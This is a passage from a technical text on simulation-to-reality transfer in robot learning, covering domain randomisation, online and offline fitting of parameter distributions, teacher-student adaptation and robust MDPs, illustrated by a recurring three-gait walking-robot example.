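Tiboni and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass. They randomised 17 parameters in simulation and ran 30 trials with each method:

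| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed wide range | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

The fixed wide range did worse than no randomisation. All ten policies trained this way had learned nothing useful and failed even in simulation, so the reality gap was not the cause. Automatic domain randomisation did much worse here than its success with the hand might suggest, which Tiboni and colleagues attribute to its inefficient use of data. With 17 parameters, it has 34 range ends to test one by one, and they did not have months of computing time as OpenAI did. Another method, which widens the distribution towards a fixed reference range, succeeded in 14 of the 30 real trials against DORAEMON's 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

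DORAEMON can also sacrifice performance to widen the training ranges. On a simulated hopping robot, Tiboni and colleagues defined success as a return above 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. The method widened the ranges and let the typical return drop about as far as each threshold allowed. A designer who sets a low threshold may therefore get a policy that copes with a great variety of environments but doesn't perform especially well in any of them.

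### Fitting the range to real data

Both of these methods widen the ranges wherever the policy performs adequately, whether or not the real environment is likely to lie there. Real measurements help show where it lies, and they can help more than any choice of width. If an engineer measured each floor before picking the gait, the robot would average 9.5, compared with 8 for the best single gait.

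SimOpt, a method by Chebotar and colleagues, repeatedly adjusts the training distribution using data from the real robot. In each round, it trains a policy on the current distribution, then runs the policy a few times on the real robot and in simulation with many sampled parameter settings. It then shifts the distribution towards the settings whose simulated movements best match the real ones. It limits each shift because the policy has only trained on the old distribution. In the peg task, the real arm missed the hole at first, but after two rounds of three real runs each, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. With a real drawer, the robot's grip slipped at first, but after one round it succeeded in all 20 trials.

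SimOpt also fitted the dependencies between parameters. A joint simulated as too springy behaves much like the real one if its damping is also higher. The fitted distribution reflected this link, which separate ranges for each parameter cannot represent.

SimOpt has the drawback of running half-trained policies on real hardware. These may be unsafe or produce useless data, as when an arm waves through the air without touching the object. Offline methods avoid this by fitting the distribution to existing recordings. BayesSim (2019) trains a neural network on simulated movements to estimate which parameter values produced them, then applies the network to real recordings. The same policy has to generate the simulated and the real movements, which is a problem if the recordings show a person guiding the robot by hand.

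Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, remove that requirement. For each recorded step, their method puts the simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded action under many sampled parameter settings, and checks how probable the real next state is given the simulated outcomes. It then adjusts the mean and spread of each parameter to make the recordings as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\big[p_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \xi)\big]$$

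The width of DROPO's ranges depends on a setting for how much of the mismatch between simulation and real data to treat as sensor noise. If the setting is too low, DROPO attributes even sensor noise to variation in mass or friction, and the ranges become too wide. If it is too high, all the mismatch is treated as noise and the ranges shrink to single values. The designer therefore still controls the width, but by choosing one number instead of a range for each parameter. In two tasks on real robots, policies trained on DROPO's distributions outperformed those trained with uniform ranges, BayesSim and another offline method.

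*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compared online and offline methods on four simulated robots. Online methods, which collect new data in each round, were limited by the quality of the current policy. Offline methods sometimes failed because replaying recorded actions in an imperfect simulator can produce movements very different from the recorded ones.

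### What the guarantees require

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, proved that the fitting approach behind DROPO finds the true parameters if it has enough data. Their first theorem states that the probability of any given error in the fitted distribution goes to zero as recordings accumulate. It assumes that:

- some parameter setting makes the simulator match reality exactly;
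- the parameters lie within known bounds, and the simulator's predictions change continuously with them;
- the recorded steps are independent draws from the real system;
- no candidate distribution makes a recorded step nearly impossible;
- the recordings cover situations in which different parameter values lead to different outcomes.

A second theorem guarantees that the estimate itself converges with probability one if there is also a limit on how sharply the fit can change with the parameters.

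Some of these conditions can be relaxed. For the first theorem, the recordings may be dependent if a fixed policy produced them and their statistics are stable over time. If the recordings don't cover enough situations, the method still narrows the answer to the set of distributions that fit them equally well. For instance, recordings in which an object never moves cannot reveal its friction. If no setting matches reality, the fit converges to whatever explains the data best, with no guarantee that a policy trained on it will work.

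With unlimited data, the fitted distribution shrinks to the true parameters, leaving nothing to randomise. The theorems therefore justify using data to estimate the real environment's parameters, but they don't establish how wide the ranges should be after 20 recordings.

### Measuring compared with widening

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches directly, although only in simulation. A simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length played the part of the real system. They estimated these two values from up to 50 test runs with noisy sensors, and then trained policies either at the estimate or on ranges around it. Returns are negative in this task, so values closer to zero are better:

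| Training | Return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| At an initial guess, no measurements | −771 |
| On a wide range that includes the true values, no measurements | −749 |
| At the estimate after 10 test runs | −344 |
| At the estimate after 50 test runs | −337 |

Training on the wide range was hardly better than training on the wrong guess, even though the range contained the true values. Once any measurements were available, randomising around the estimate lowered performance, by 165 to 198 points for the widest range. This happened even though the estimates were inexact, with more than half the error of the initial guess after 50 runs. A wide range helped in only one condition, when the initial guess was especially far off and there were no measurements.

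These results favour measurement partly because of how the experiment was set up. Only two values were unknown, and the training simulator used the same equations as the hidden pendulum, so the correct values would have made it match exactly. Rizvi and Tomar also note that policies trained on the widest ranges may have needed more training. They expect a wide range to be more useful when the simulator omits something that no choice of mass and length can reproduce, such as play in the gears.

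*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring first and then randomising around the remaining uncertainty. Akkaya and colleagues did roughly this with OpenAI's robot hand. They recorded how its joints responded to commands and adjusted the simulated joints to match, which improved performance considerably. The cube was too complicated to match in this way, so they calibrated it only crudely and relied on wide ranges to cover the remaining uncertainty.

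## Policies that work out which environment they are in

A policy with some memory of recent events can estimate a floor's properties while it runs, whereas an engineer who measures one floor before training has to start again for the next.

Suppose the robot with three gaits can begin with a careful test step, which reduces its return by 1 and reveals whether the floor is slippery. It then picks the best gait for that floor. Its return is 10 − 1 = 9 on a grippy floor and 5 − 1 = 4 on a slippery one, so the average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. The best fixed gait, the fast one, averages 8.

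Testing is worthwhile only when there is enough uncertainty about the floor. If a fraction $p$ of floors is slippery, testing averages $9 - 5p$, which beats every fixed gait when $p$ is between about 7% and 80%. Below that range, the fast gait has a better average despite scoring −10 on slippery floors. Above it, the slow gait does better. The test also has to be reliable. At $p = 10\%$, if it is wrong 10% of the time on both kinds of floor and the robot always acts on the result, the average drops to 7.9.

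The policy's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes, so the same sensor reading can lead to a fast stride on one floor and a slow one on another. OpenAI's robot hand used this kind of policy.

### The latent MDP

*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies a formal version of this problem. A latent MDP is a set of $M$ MDPs with the same states and actions, each with a probability $w_m$. Each episode starts with a random draw of one MDP according to these probabilities, and the agent acts in it for the whole episode without being told which one it is. Domain randomisation with one draw per episode poses the same problem.

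If the agent knows the $M$ candidates, it can keep a belief $b_t(m)$, the probability that it is in environment $m$. After each step, it multiplies this belief by how probable the latest outcome was in that environment, and rescales so that the beliefs add up to one:

$$b_{t+1}(m) = \frac{b_t(m)\; p_m(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\sum_k b_t(k)\; p_k(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

Suppose a foot slips on 5% of steps on a grippy floor and on 60% of steps on a slippery one. The robot starts with a 10% belief that the floor is slippery. One slip raises this to 57%, and the medium gait then has the highest expected return. A second slip raises it to 94%, and the slow gait becomes best. The best gait therefore depends on how often the foot has slipped, which the robot's current posture does not show.

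A policy without memory can do much worse than one with memory. If rewards are never negative, the best memoryless policy across $M$ environments earns at least $1/M$ of what the best policy with memory earns, which is only 1% when there are 100 environments. It can reach this bound by specialising in the environment that contributes most to the total.

Computing the best policy with memory exactly is PSPACE-hard even when all the environments are known, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Kwon and colleagues also proved that a learner that doesn't know the environments may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $M$.

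### How much the best policy loses

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, set this difficulty aside. They assume that training has found the best policy with memory, $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, for environments drawn with equal probability. They then compare it with the best policy for the real environment $\xi^*$:

$$\text{Loss} = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \xi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DR}}, \xi^*)$$

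This loss compares the two policies in the real environment, whereas the performance gap compares one policy in simulation and in reality. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has $H$ steps, so the loss cannot exceed $H$.

For $M$ environments, Chen and colleagues proved that

$$\text{Loss} = O\big(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\big)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route, for the hardest pair of states. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of $H$. If an episode is 100 times as long, the bound on the total loss is about 10 times as high, and the bound on the loss per step is about a tenth of what it was.

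No policy can improve on the square root in general. For any policy, there is a set of $M$ environments, including the real one, in which it loses at least a constant times $\sqrt{DMH}$. The hard cases resemble a row of levers where one gives a reward slightly more often than the rest, so finding it takes many pulls. The upper and lower bounds match in $H$ but not in $M$, since the upper bound grows as $M^{1.5}$ and the lower bound as $M^{0.5}$.

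The loss is much smaller when the environments are easy to tell apart. Suppose that for any two of them there is some state and action where the next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least $\delta$. Then

$$\text{Loss} = O\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\, \log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of states. This bound is polylogarithmic in $H$, meaning that it grows like a power of the logarithm of $H$, far more slowly than a square root. Fickinger and colleagues later reduced its three logarithmic factors in $H$ to one. The other factors can still be large, since $1/\delta^4$ is 10,000 when $\delta$ is 0.1.

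### The proof by comparison

Chen and colleagues do not need to know how the trained policy behaves. They construct a simpler policy and use the fact that the trained one has at least as good an average. When the environments are easy to tell apart, the simpler policy explores and then exploits:

1. Pick two of the remaining candidate environments.
2. Find the state and action where their predictions differ most, and go there repeatedly to collect samples.
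3. Discard the candidate that explains the samples less well.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains, then follow the best policy for it.

If some candidates are nearly identical, telling them apart could take the whole episode. In that case, the comparison policy follows the best policy for the most promising candidate and discards that candidate only when outcomes clearly differ from its predictions. Even if the candidate is wrong, following its policy loses little reward as long as its predictions keep coming true.

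Suppose the comparison policy loses at most $C$ in every environment. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Losses are never negative, so in the worst case the trained policy's entire loss falls in one environment, where it is at most $M \times C$.

The same argument works for the three gaits. The robot that tests first loses 1 on either floor compared with a robot that already knows the floor. The best policy on average therefore has an average loss of at most 1. Slippery floors make up a tenth of the draws, so that policy loses at most 1/0.1 = 10 on them. Testing first is the best policy on average, so the actual loss on slippery floors is only 1.

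### Where the guarantee stops

The theorems assume that the real environment belongs to the training set, so they do not apply to a robot that has trained on hard floors and has to cross a carpet.

They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so exploring does no permanent damage. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to a row of $M$ closed doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the others lead to rooms that give none, and no room has an exit. The good door differs between environments, and nothing reveals it in advance, so the agent has to guess. Memory doesn't help because the agent learns the answer only when it can no longer act on it. The expected loss grows in proportion to $H$. A robot that can discover a stairwell only by falling into it faces a similar problem.

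Friction and mass vary continuously, so training will almost never draw their exact real values. For this case the bound depends on how often training draws something close to them:

$$\text{Loss} = O\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H \log(H \mathcal{N})}}{\nu_\varepsilon} + L\varepsilon\right)$$

Here $\nu_\varepsilon$ is the probability of drawing an environment within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one, $L$ limits how fast the policy's return changes with that distance, and $d$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure the complexity of the set of environments. Doubling ten ranges divides $\nu_\varepsilon$ by 1,024, which makes the first term 1,024 times as large even if nothing else changes. The loss cannot exceed $H$, so a bound above $H$ is uninformative, and episodes would have to be roughly a million times longer to make it informative again.

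The factor of 1,024 comes from the pessimistic step in the proof, which assigns the whole loss to environments near the real one, so the actual loss may rise by less. For the gaits, that step gave a bound of 10 when the true loss was 1. A policy that identifies all environments about equally quickly loses a similar amount in each, however wide the ranges are. The theorem therefore gives a weaker guarantee for wide ranges, but this is not evidence that wide ranges perform badly.

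The pessimistic case can occur, though, as another example by Chen and colleagues shows. A safe action earns 0.5 per step. A second action earns 1 in one of $4H + 5$ environments and less than 0.25 in the others. Trying the second action once gives up at least 0.25 in almost every environment, while the expected gain from discovering the exception is below 0.125. The policy that is best on average therefore never tries it, and in the exceptional environment earns 0.5 less per step than it could. The same happens with the gaits when fewer than about 7% of floors are slippery. The robot skips the test, uses the fast gait and loses 15 on a slippery floor.

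### Uncertainty from too little training

In these examples, no sensor reveals the environment directly. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained in too few environments faces similar uncertainty even when it can observe everything.

They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. After enough practice in the training zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the map. But the robot hasn't learned to read maps well enough and may misread the one in a new zoo, where looking through the windows could be the better strategy.

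Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. The agent's training experience is consistent with many possible MDPs, some more probable than others. Each episode takes place in one of these MDPs, drawn according to its probability, and the agent observes the state but not which MDP it is in. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy generally needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about the MDP.

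In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in an image. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess and could keep guessing until it was right. A standard algorithm learned to always give the same answer for a given image, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess indefinitely. If an image is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4, guessing "shirt" and then "coat" gives 0.4 wrong guesses on average. The best memoryless policy guesses at random, choosing "shirt" 55% of the time, and averages about one wrong guess.

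Under this kind of uncertainty, the best policy may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. For example, the robot's test step would be wasted on any floor the robot already knew.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical approximation called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalises each one for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels of each of four video games, LEEP outperformed a standard algorithm on new levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm ended up worse on new mazes than its untrained starting policy, but LEEP did not. An ensemble without the penalty helped less. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that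 four policies are a crude substitute for the full range of possible MDPs.

### Teachers and students

Adaptive policies are easier to train in simulation because the sampled values of mass and friction are known. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns with these values, called privileged information, as an input. A student policy, which receives only what the real robot's sensors can provide, then learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour or its internal representation of the environment.

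Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation, applied this to the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. Training had two phases:

1. The simulator supplied 17 numbers describing the payload, motor strength, friction and local terrain height. An encoder $\mu$ compressed them into eight numbers, $z_t = \mu(e_t)$, which a base policy used together with the robot's state to choose its next movement. Reinforcement learning trained both networks for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about a day on a desktop computer.
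2. An adaptation module learned to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, covering half a second, by minimising $\|\hat{z}_t - z_t\|^2$. This took another three hours.

During the second phase, the simulated robot walked using the module's own estimates, which were poor at first, so the module learned from stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, the module updated its estimate ten times a second, and the base policy acted a hundred times a second.

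Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, over 3,000 episodes each:

| What the policy knew about the environment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The true encoding (the teacher) | 76.2% |
| An encoding estimated from recent movement (RMA) | 73.5% |
| Nothing, after ordinary domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Physical quantities estimated from recent movement | 56.5% |

RMA closed about 80% of the gap between ordinary domain randomisation and the teacher. Estimating the eight-number encoding worked better than estimating the physical quantities, probably because different combinations of mass and friction can require the same response, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. Conditions in the test changed about once a second on average, which favoured fast adaptation. The test's parameter ranges were only slightly wider than those in training. For example, payloads went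 up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg.

The real A1 crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked on sand and mud without a failure. It also carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module switched off, it mostly stopped moving forward at loads above 8 kg. Kumar and colleagues did not test the ordinary randomised policy on the robot, to avoid damaging it, so the evidence for an advantage over domain randomisation comes from the simulated results.

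*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* points out that a student may be unable to imitate its teacher exactly if the teacher relies on something the student's history does not reveal. The student then needs more sensors or a response that works without the missing information. The three-gait example has a related problem, because a teacher that knows the floor never takes a test step, so a student that only imitates it never learns to test. RMA avoids this because ordinary walking already provides information about the load and the ground, which affect the difference between commanded and actual joint movements.

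Later methods train the teacher and student together. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes one, regularized online adaptation, which encourages the teacher to use an encoding that the student can predict from its own history. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) also trains both at once, and they share the network that chooses actions. *HEFT* (2026), which uses teacher-student training for a humanoid carrying heavy loads, adds a final stage in which the student trains with its own estimates.

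Another option is to give the privileged information only to the network that estimates future returns, as Peng and colleagues did with their puck-pushing arm. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) notes that a policy that observes much less than this network may struggle to learn complex behaviour from reward alone.

### Changing bodies and longer memories

More recent work has extended adaptation from the ground and the load to the robot's own body. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a module to estimate a four-legged robot's joint limits and body mass. In simulation, it detected a sudden change within 0.4 seconds. The real robot kept walking with a locked leg or a 5 kg load, whereas policies without adaptation failed. Training had covered loads of up to 7 kg. Estimating physical quantities directly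 worked well here, unlike in RMA, perhaps because only two kinds of change were involved.

Half a second of memory may be too short when the possible bodies differ more. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a single policy on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy can remember about the last 18 seconds, including what happened before a fall. Training maximises the total reward over several attempts, so the policy can benefit from a poor first attempt if it learns something about its body.

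Liu and colleagues tested it in simulation on ten existing robots that were not in the training set. The score is the average progress towards a target, where 1 is the maximum:

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the robot in question | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 |
| Told the robot's body plan, with a short memory | 0.78 |
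| Same training as LocoFormer, with an older type of memory network | 0.37 |

The policy in the last row also had a memory, so memory alone was not enough. The type of network mattered a great deal. When Liu and colleagues doubled the randomisation used in training, the more time LocoFormer had to adapt beforehand, the longer it stayed upright. It also walked on a real robot with one knee locked, a fault that was not part of its training.

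### Unfamiliar environments

An adaptive policy may treat an unfamiliar environment as if it were the most similar one from its training. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) argues that online adaptation methods end up "merely selecting the most suitable dynamics model from the training distribution". Data from the real robot change the policy's inputs but not the policy itself.

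Suppose the robot that counts slips walks onto a thick carpet, where its feet sink in but never slide. Each step without a slip is more probable on a grippy floor than on a slippery one. After five such steps, the robot's belief that the floor is slippery falls from 10% to about 0.15%, so it keeps using the fast gait, which may trip it. The robot becomes almost certain that the floor is grippy because its probabilities must sum to one over the two floors in its model, and neither is carpet. A learned adaptation module does not usually calculate these probabilities, but it can make the same mistake, since every target it learned to predict came from a training environment.

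In unfamiliar conditions, the response learned for the most similar known environment is sometimes good enough, as it apparently was for the A1 on sand and mud, which its simulator did not model. But a policy can have high confidence in the best match among known environments even when none of them fits well. It therefore needs a separate check to recognise unfamiliar conditions and fall back on safer behaviour.

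## Optimising for the worst case

Control engineers learned in the 1970s that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail when the real system differs slightly from that model. A standard design of the time combined a filter, which estimated the system's state from noisy sensors, with a controller that used the estimate to minimise a quadratic cost. If the sensors measured the full state, no filter was necessary, and the controller was guaranteed to tolerate an error of up to a factor of two in the strength of its actuators. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no similar guarantee exists for the design with a filter.

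Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one input and one sensor. With the cost weight and the noise level both set to 1, the system becomes unstable if the input is 6% stronger than the model assumes. With both set to 1,000, an excess of 0.1% is enough. The optimal controller has almost no safety margin because the objective does not reward one, whereas robust optimisation includes the margin in the objective.

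### The robust MDP

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of models, and judges a policy by its return under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, p)$$

It amounts to a game in which the agent commits to a policy and nature then picks the model that hurts this policy most.

If the set contains both floors, the worst-case returns of the fast, medium and slow gaits are −10, 3 and 5, so the robot walks slowly everywhere. Its average return per crossing is then 3 lower than with the fast gait. A designer who knows more can use a smaller set. For example, if the probability of a slippery floor is uncertain but at most 0.3, the worst-case average returns are 4, 6.5 and 5, so the robot uses the medium gait.

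For these gaits the worst model is always the one with the most slippery floors, so training on 30% slippery floors would give the same answer. In general, the worst model depends on the policy. If a robot in spiked shoes earned 2 on grippy floors and 9 on slippery ones, its worst case would be grippy floors.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to solve such problems when the states and actions are few enough to list. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the best return the agent can guarantee from there. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

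$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum. Robust value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for $V$, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as the new $V$. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in the ordinary case.

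Iyengar compared the running times of the robust and ordinary methods on random problems. With 500 states and 10 actions, both took about 150 iterations, but each robust iteration took nearly twice as long. With 2,000 states, the robust method took almost five times as long in total.

Another of Iyengar's experiments compared robust and ordinary policies for deciding when to stop a random process whose transition probabilities were estimated from a sample. A robust policy designed for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimates were exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much under the worst probabilities in the uncertainty set. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, which would explain the small loss. The test used the same uncertainty set as the design, so it does not show how the policy would perform outside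 that set.

Robots with continuous sensor readings have too many states to list, so neural-network methods only approximate the worst case. Robust predictive control applies a similar idea to short plans.

### Choosing the uncertainty set

A common choice is to include every distribution within some distance $\rho$, the radius, of the nominal distribution $p_0$. Three distances are standard:

$$\text{Total variation:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |p(s') - p_0(s')|$$

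$$\text{Chi-squared:}\quad \sum_{s'} \frac{(p(s') - p_0(s'))^2}{p_0(s')}$$

$$\text{Kullback-Leibler (KL):}\quad \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{p_0(s')}$$

They treat rare events very differently. The table takes, for each distance, the radius that raises the probability of a slippery floor from a nominal 10% to at most 30%, and then applies the same radius to other nominal values:

| Distance | Radius | Highest probability if the nominal is 10% | If it is 1% | If it is 0% |
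|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Chi-squared | 0.44 | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| KL | 0.15 | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Chi-squared and KL sets never include an outcome to which the nominal model gives zero probability, however large the radius. If the simulator has no thick carpet, neither set protects the robot against it. A total variation set can include such an outcome, but only if the designer has listed it as a possible state.

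The radius can come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) uses past observations to build a region that contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then finds the policy with the best worst case in that region. If the region contains the true model, the policy's real expected return is at least as high as the calculated worst case.

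Iyengar gives an approximate formula for the radius of a KL set. With two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the radius is about $1.9/n$ after $n$ observations. If the designer has inspected 100 floors and found 10 slippery, the set allows up to 16% slippery floors, and the medium gait has the best worst case. If the designer had instead found 100 slippery floors out of 1,000, the limit would fall to 12% and the fast gait would have the best worst case. The estimate is 10% in both cases, but the larger sample lets the robot be less cautious.

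### Finding the worst distribution

For KL sets, the minimum in the robust Bellman equation reduces to a search over one number, even though nature chooses a probability for every possible next state. If $v(s')$ is the reward plus discounted value of ending up in $s'$, nature minimises $\sum p(s')v(s')$ while keeping $p$ within the radius $\rho$.

The first step is to replace the limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of KL distance:

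$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') + \lambda\Big(\sum_{s'} p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{p_0(s')} - \rho\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(s')$ to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives

$$p(s') = \frac{p_0(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}}{\sum_{x} p_0(x)\,e^{-v(x)/\lambda}}$$

Nature therefore multiplies the nominal probability of each outcome by a factor that grows as the outcome gets worse. A low price makes this tilt steep, and a high price leaves the distribution close to nominal. Putting this $p$ back into the expression and choosing the price that makes the limit hold gives the dual form:

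$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[v] = \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\rho\Big\}$$

The expectation on the right uses only the nominal model, and $\lambda$ is a single number however many states there are. The function has one peak, so bisection can find it.

For the medium gait, $v$ is 8 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. With a radius of 0.154, the best multiplier is about 3.7. The first term is then 7.07 and the second subtracts 0.57, which gives the worst-case average of 6.5 found earlier.

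### Why the worst case can be too pessimistic

The robust Bellman equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that nature can choose the worst distribution separately for each state and action. Nature's current choice does not limit its later ones, so the agent can work backwards, giving each later state its own worst-case value.

Without this separation, the problem can become intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Wiesemann and colleagues that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist.

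Under a weaker version, s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions in that state. Suppose a robot must take one of two corridors and knows only that one has been waxed. The reward is 0 for the waxed corridor and 1 for the other. If nature chooses separately for each action, both corridors count as waxed and the robot's guaranteed reward is 0. If nature must choose one corridor to wax, the robot can guarantee an average reward of 0.5 by tossing a coin. Li, Hu and colleagues point out that this is about as far as the method extends, because whenever the Bellman equation gives the correct worst case for every policy, an equivalent s-rectangular problem exists.

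Neither version can represent a floor that stays the same from one state to the next. Consider a task with two steps, which the robot may also refuse for a return of 0:

| Floor | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grippy throughout | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Slippery throughout | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Slippery, then grippy | −2 | −2 | −4 |

If the floor cannot change, the robot earns 2 on any floor, so it should accept the task. Under rectangularity, the floor may be slippery for the first step and grippy for the second. The worst case is then −4, so the robot refuses the task even though it would profit on any fixed floor.

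Iyengar gives a similar example with an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and then reveals its colour. The probability of red is one third. But if the assumed mixture may differ between the two announcements, the probability of red can be anything from one ninth to one.

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, accept this pessimism to make the problem solvable. They build the uncertainty set assuming that the true probabilities never change, but compute the policy as if nature could vary them over time. This gives a valid but possibly loose bound on the real worst case.

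Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the application. Iyengar contrasts a road network, where traffic may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with a data network, where messages return so quickly that delays are probably the same. Iyengar also proved that if the policy depends only on the current state, nature gains nothing by changing its choice between visits to the same state. The problem in the two-step task comes from nature choosing differently in different states.

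Rectangularity also removes the reason to learn about the environment. If nature chooses afresh every time, a fixed rule without memory does as well as any other. Suppose again that at most 30% of floors are slippery, and that the robot can test the floor first, which reduces its reward by 1. If the floor stays the same after the test, testing guarantees an average of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, which beats the medium gait's 6.5. If nature may pick a new floor after the test, the result is useless and testing guarantees only 5.5.

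Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, describe the adversary's power in the standard approach as "replenished at every point in time". In their alternative, the adversary changes the probabilities of the unknown parameters once, at the start, and the parameters then stay fixed. In the examples here, the robot would then accept the two-step task and test the floor. The KL dual still works, with the return under each parameter setting in place of $v$, but the backward calculation does not. They instead alternate between finding the best $\lambda$ for the current policy and improving the policy for that $\lambda$. They tested the method on a simulated control problem and on choosing investments. The optimisation is not convex, so it may settle on a policy that is not the best.

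### Robustness as a penalty

For small uncertainty sets, the worst case equals the nominal average minus a penalty for spread:

$$\text{Total variation:}\quad \mathbb{E}[v] - \rho\,(\max v - \min v)$$

$$\text{Chi-squared:}\quad \mathbb{E}[v] - \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

$$\text{KL:}\quad \mathbb{E}[v] - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(v)} \quad \text{(approximately)}$$

All averages and variances here use the nominal model. Iyengar's results imply the first two formulas, which are exact until the worst-case model gives some outcome zero probability. With a chi-squared radius of 0.44, each gait's score is its average minus two thirds of its standard deviation. The fast gait averages 8 with a standard deviation of 6, so it scores 4. The medium gait averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so it scores 6.5.

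Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use the KL formula in place of the exact minimum. The formula is less accurate for larger sets, and at the radius of 0.154 it gives the fast gait about 4.7 when the exact value is 4. Their proof that value iteration converges requires $\gamma(1 + \sqrt{2\rho}) < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the radius must be below about 0.00005, although they report that the method often works well beyond this limit.

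Adding such a term to an objective is a form of regularisation. Reinforcement learning more often uses a regulariser that rewards random behaviour: a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This too has a worst-case interpretation. For a single decision,

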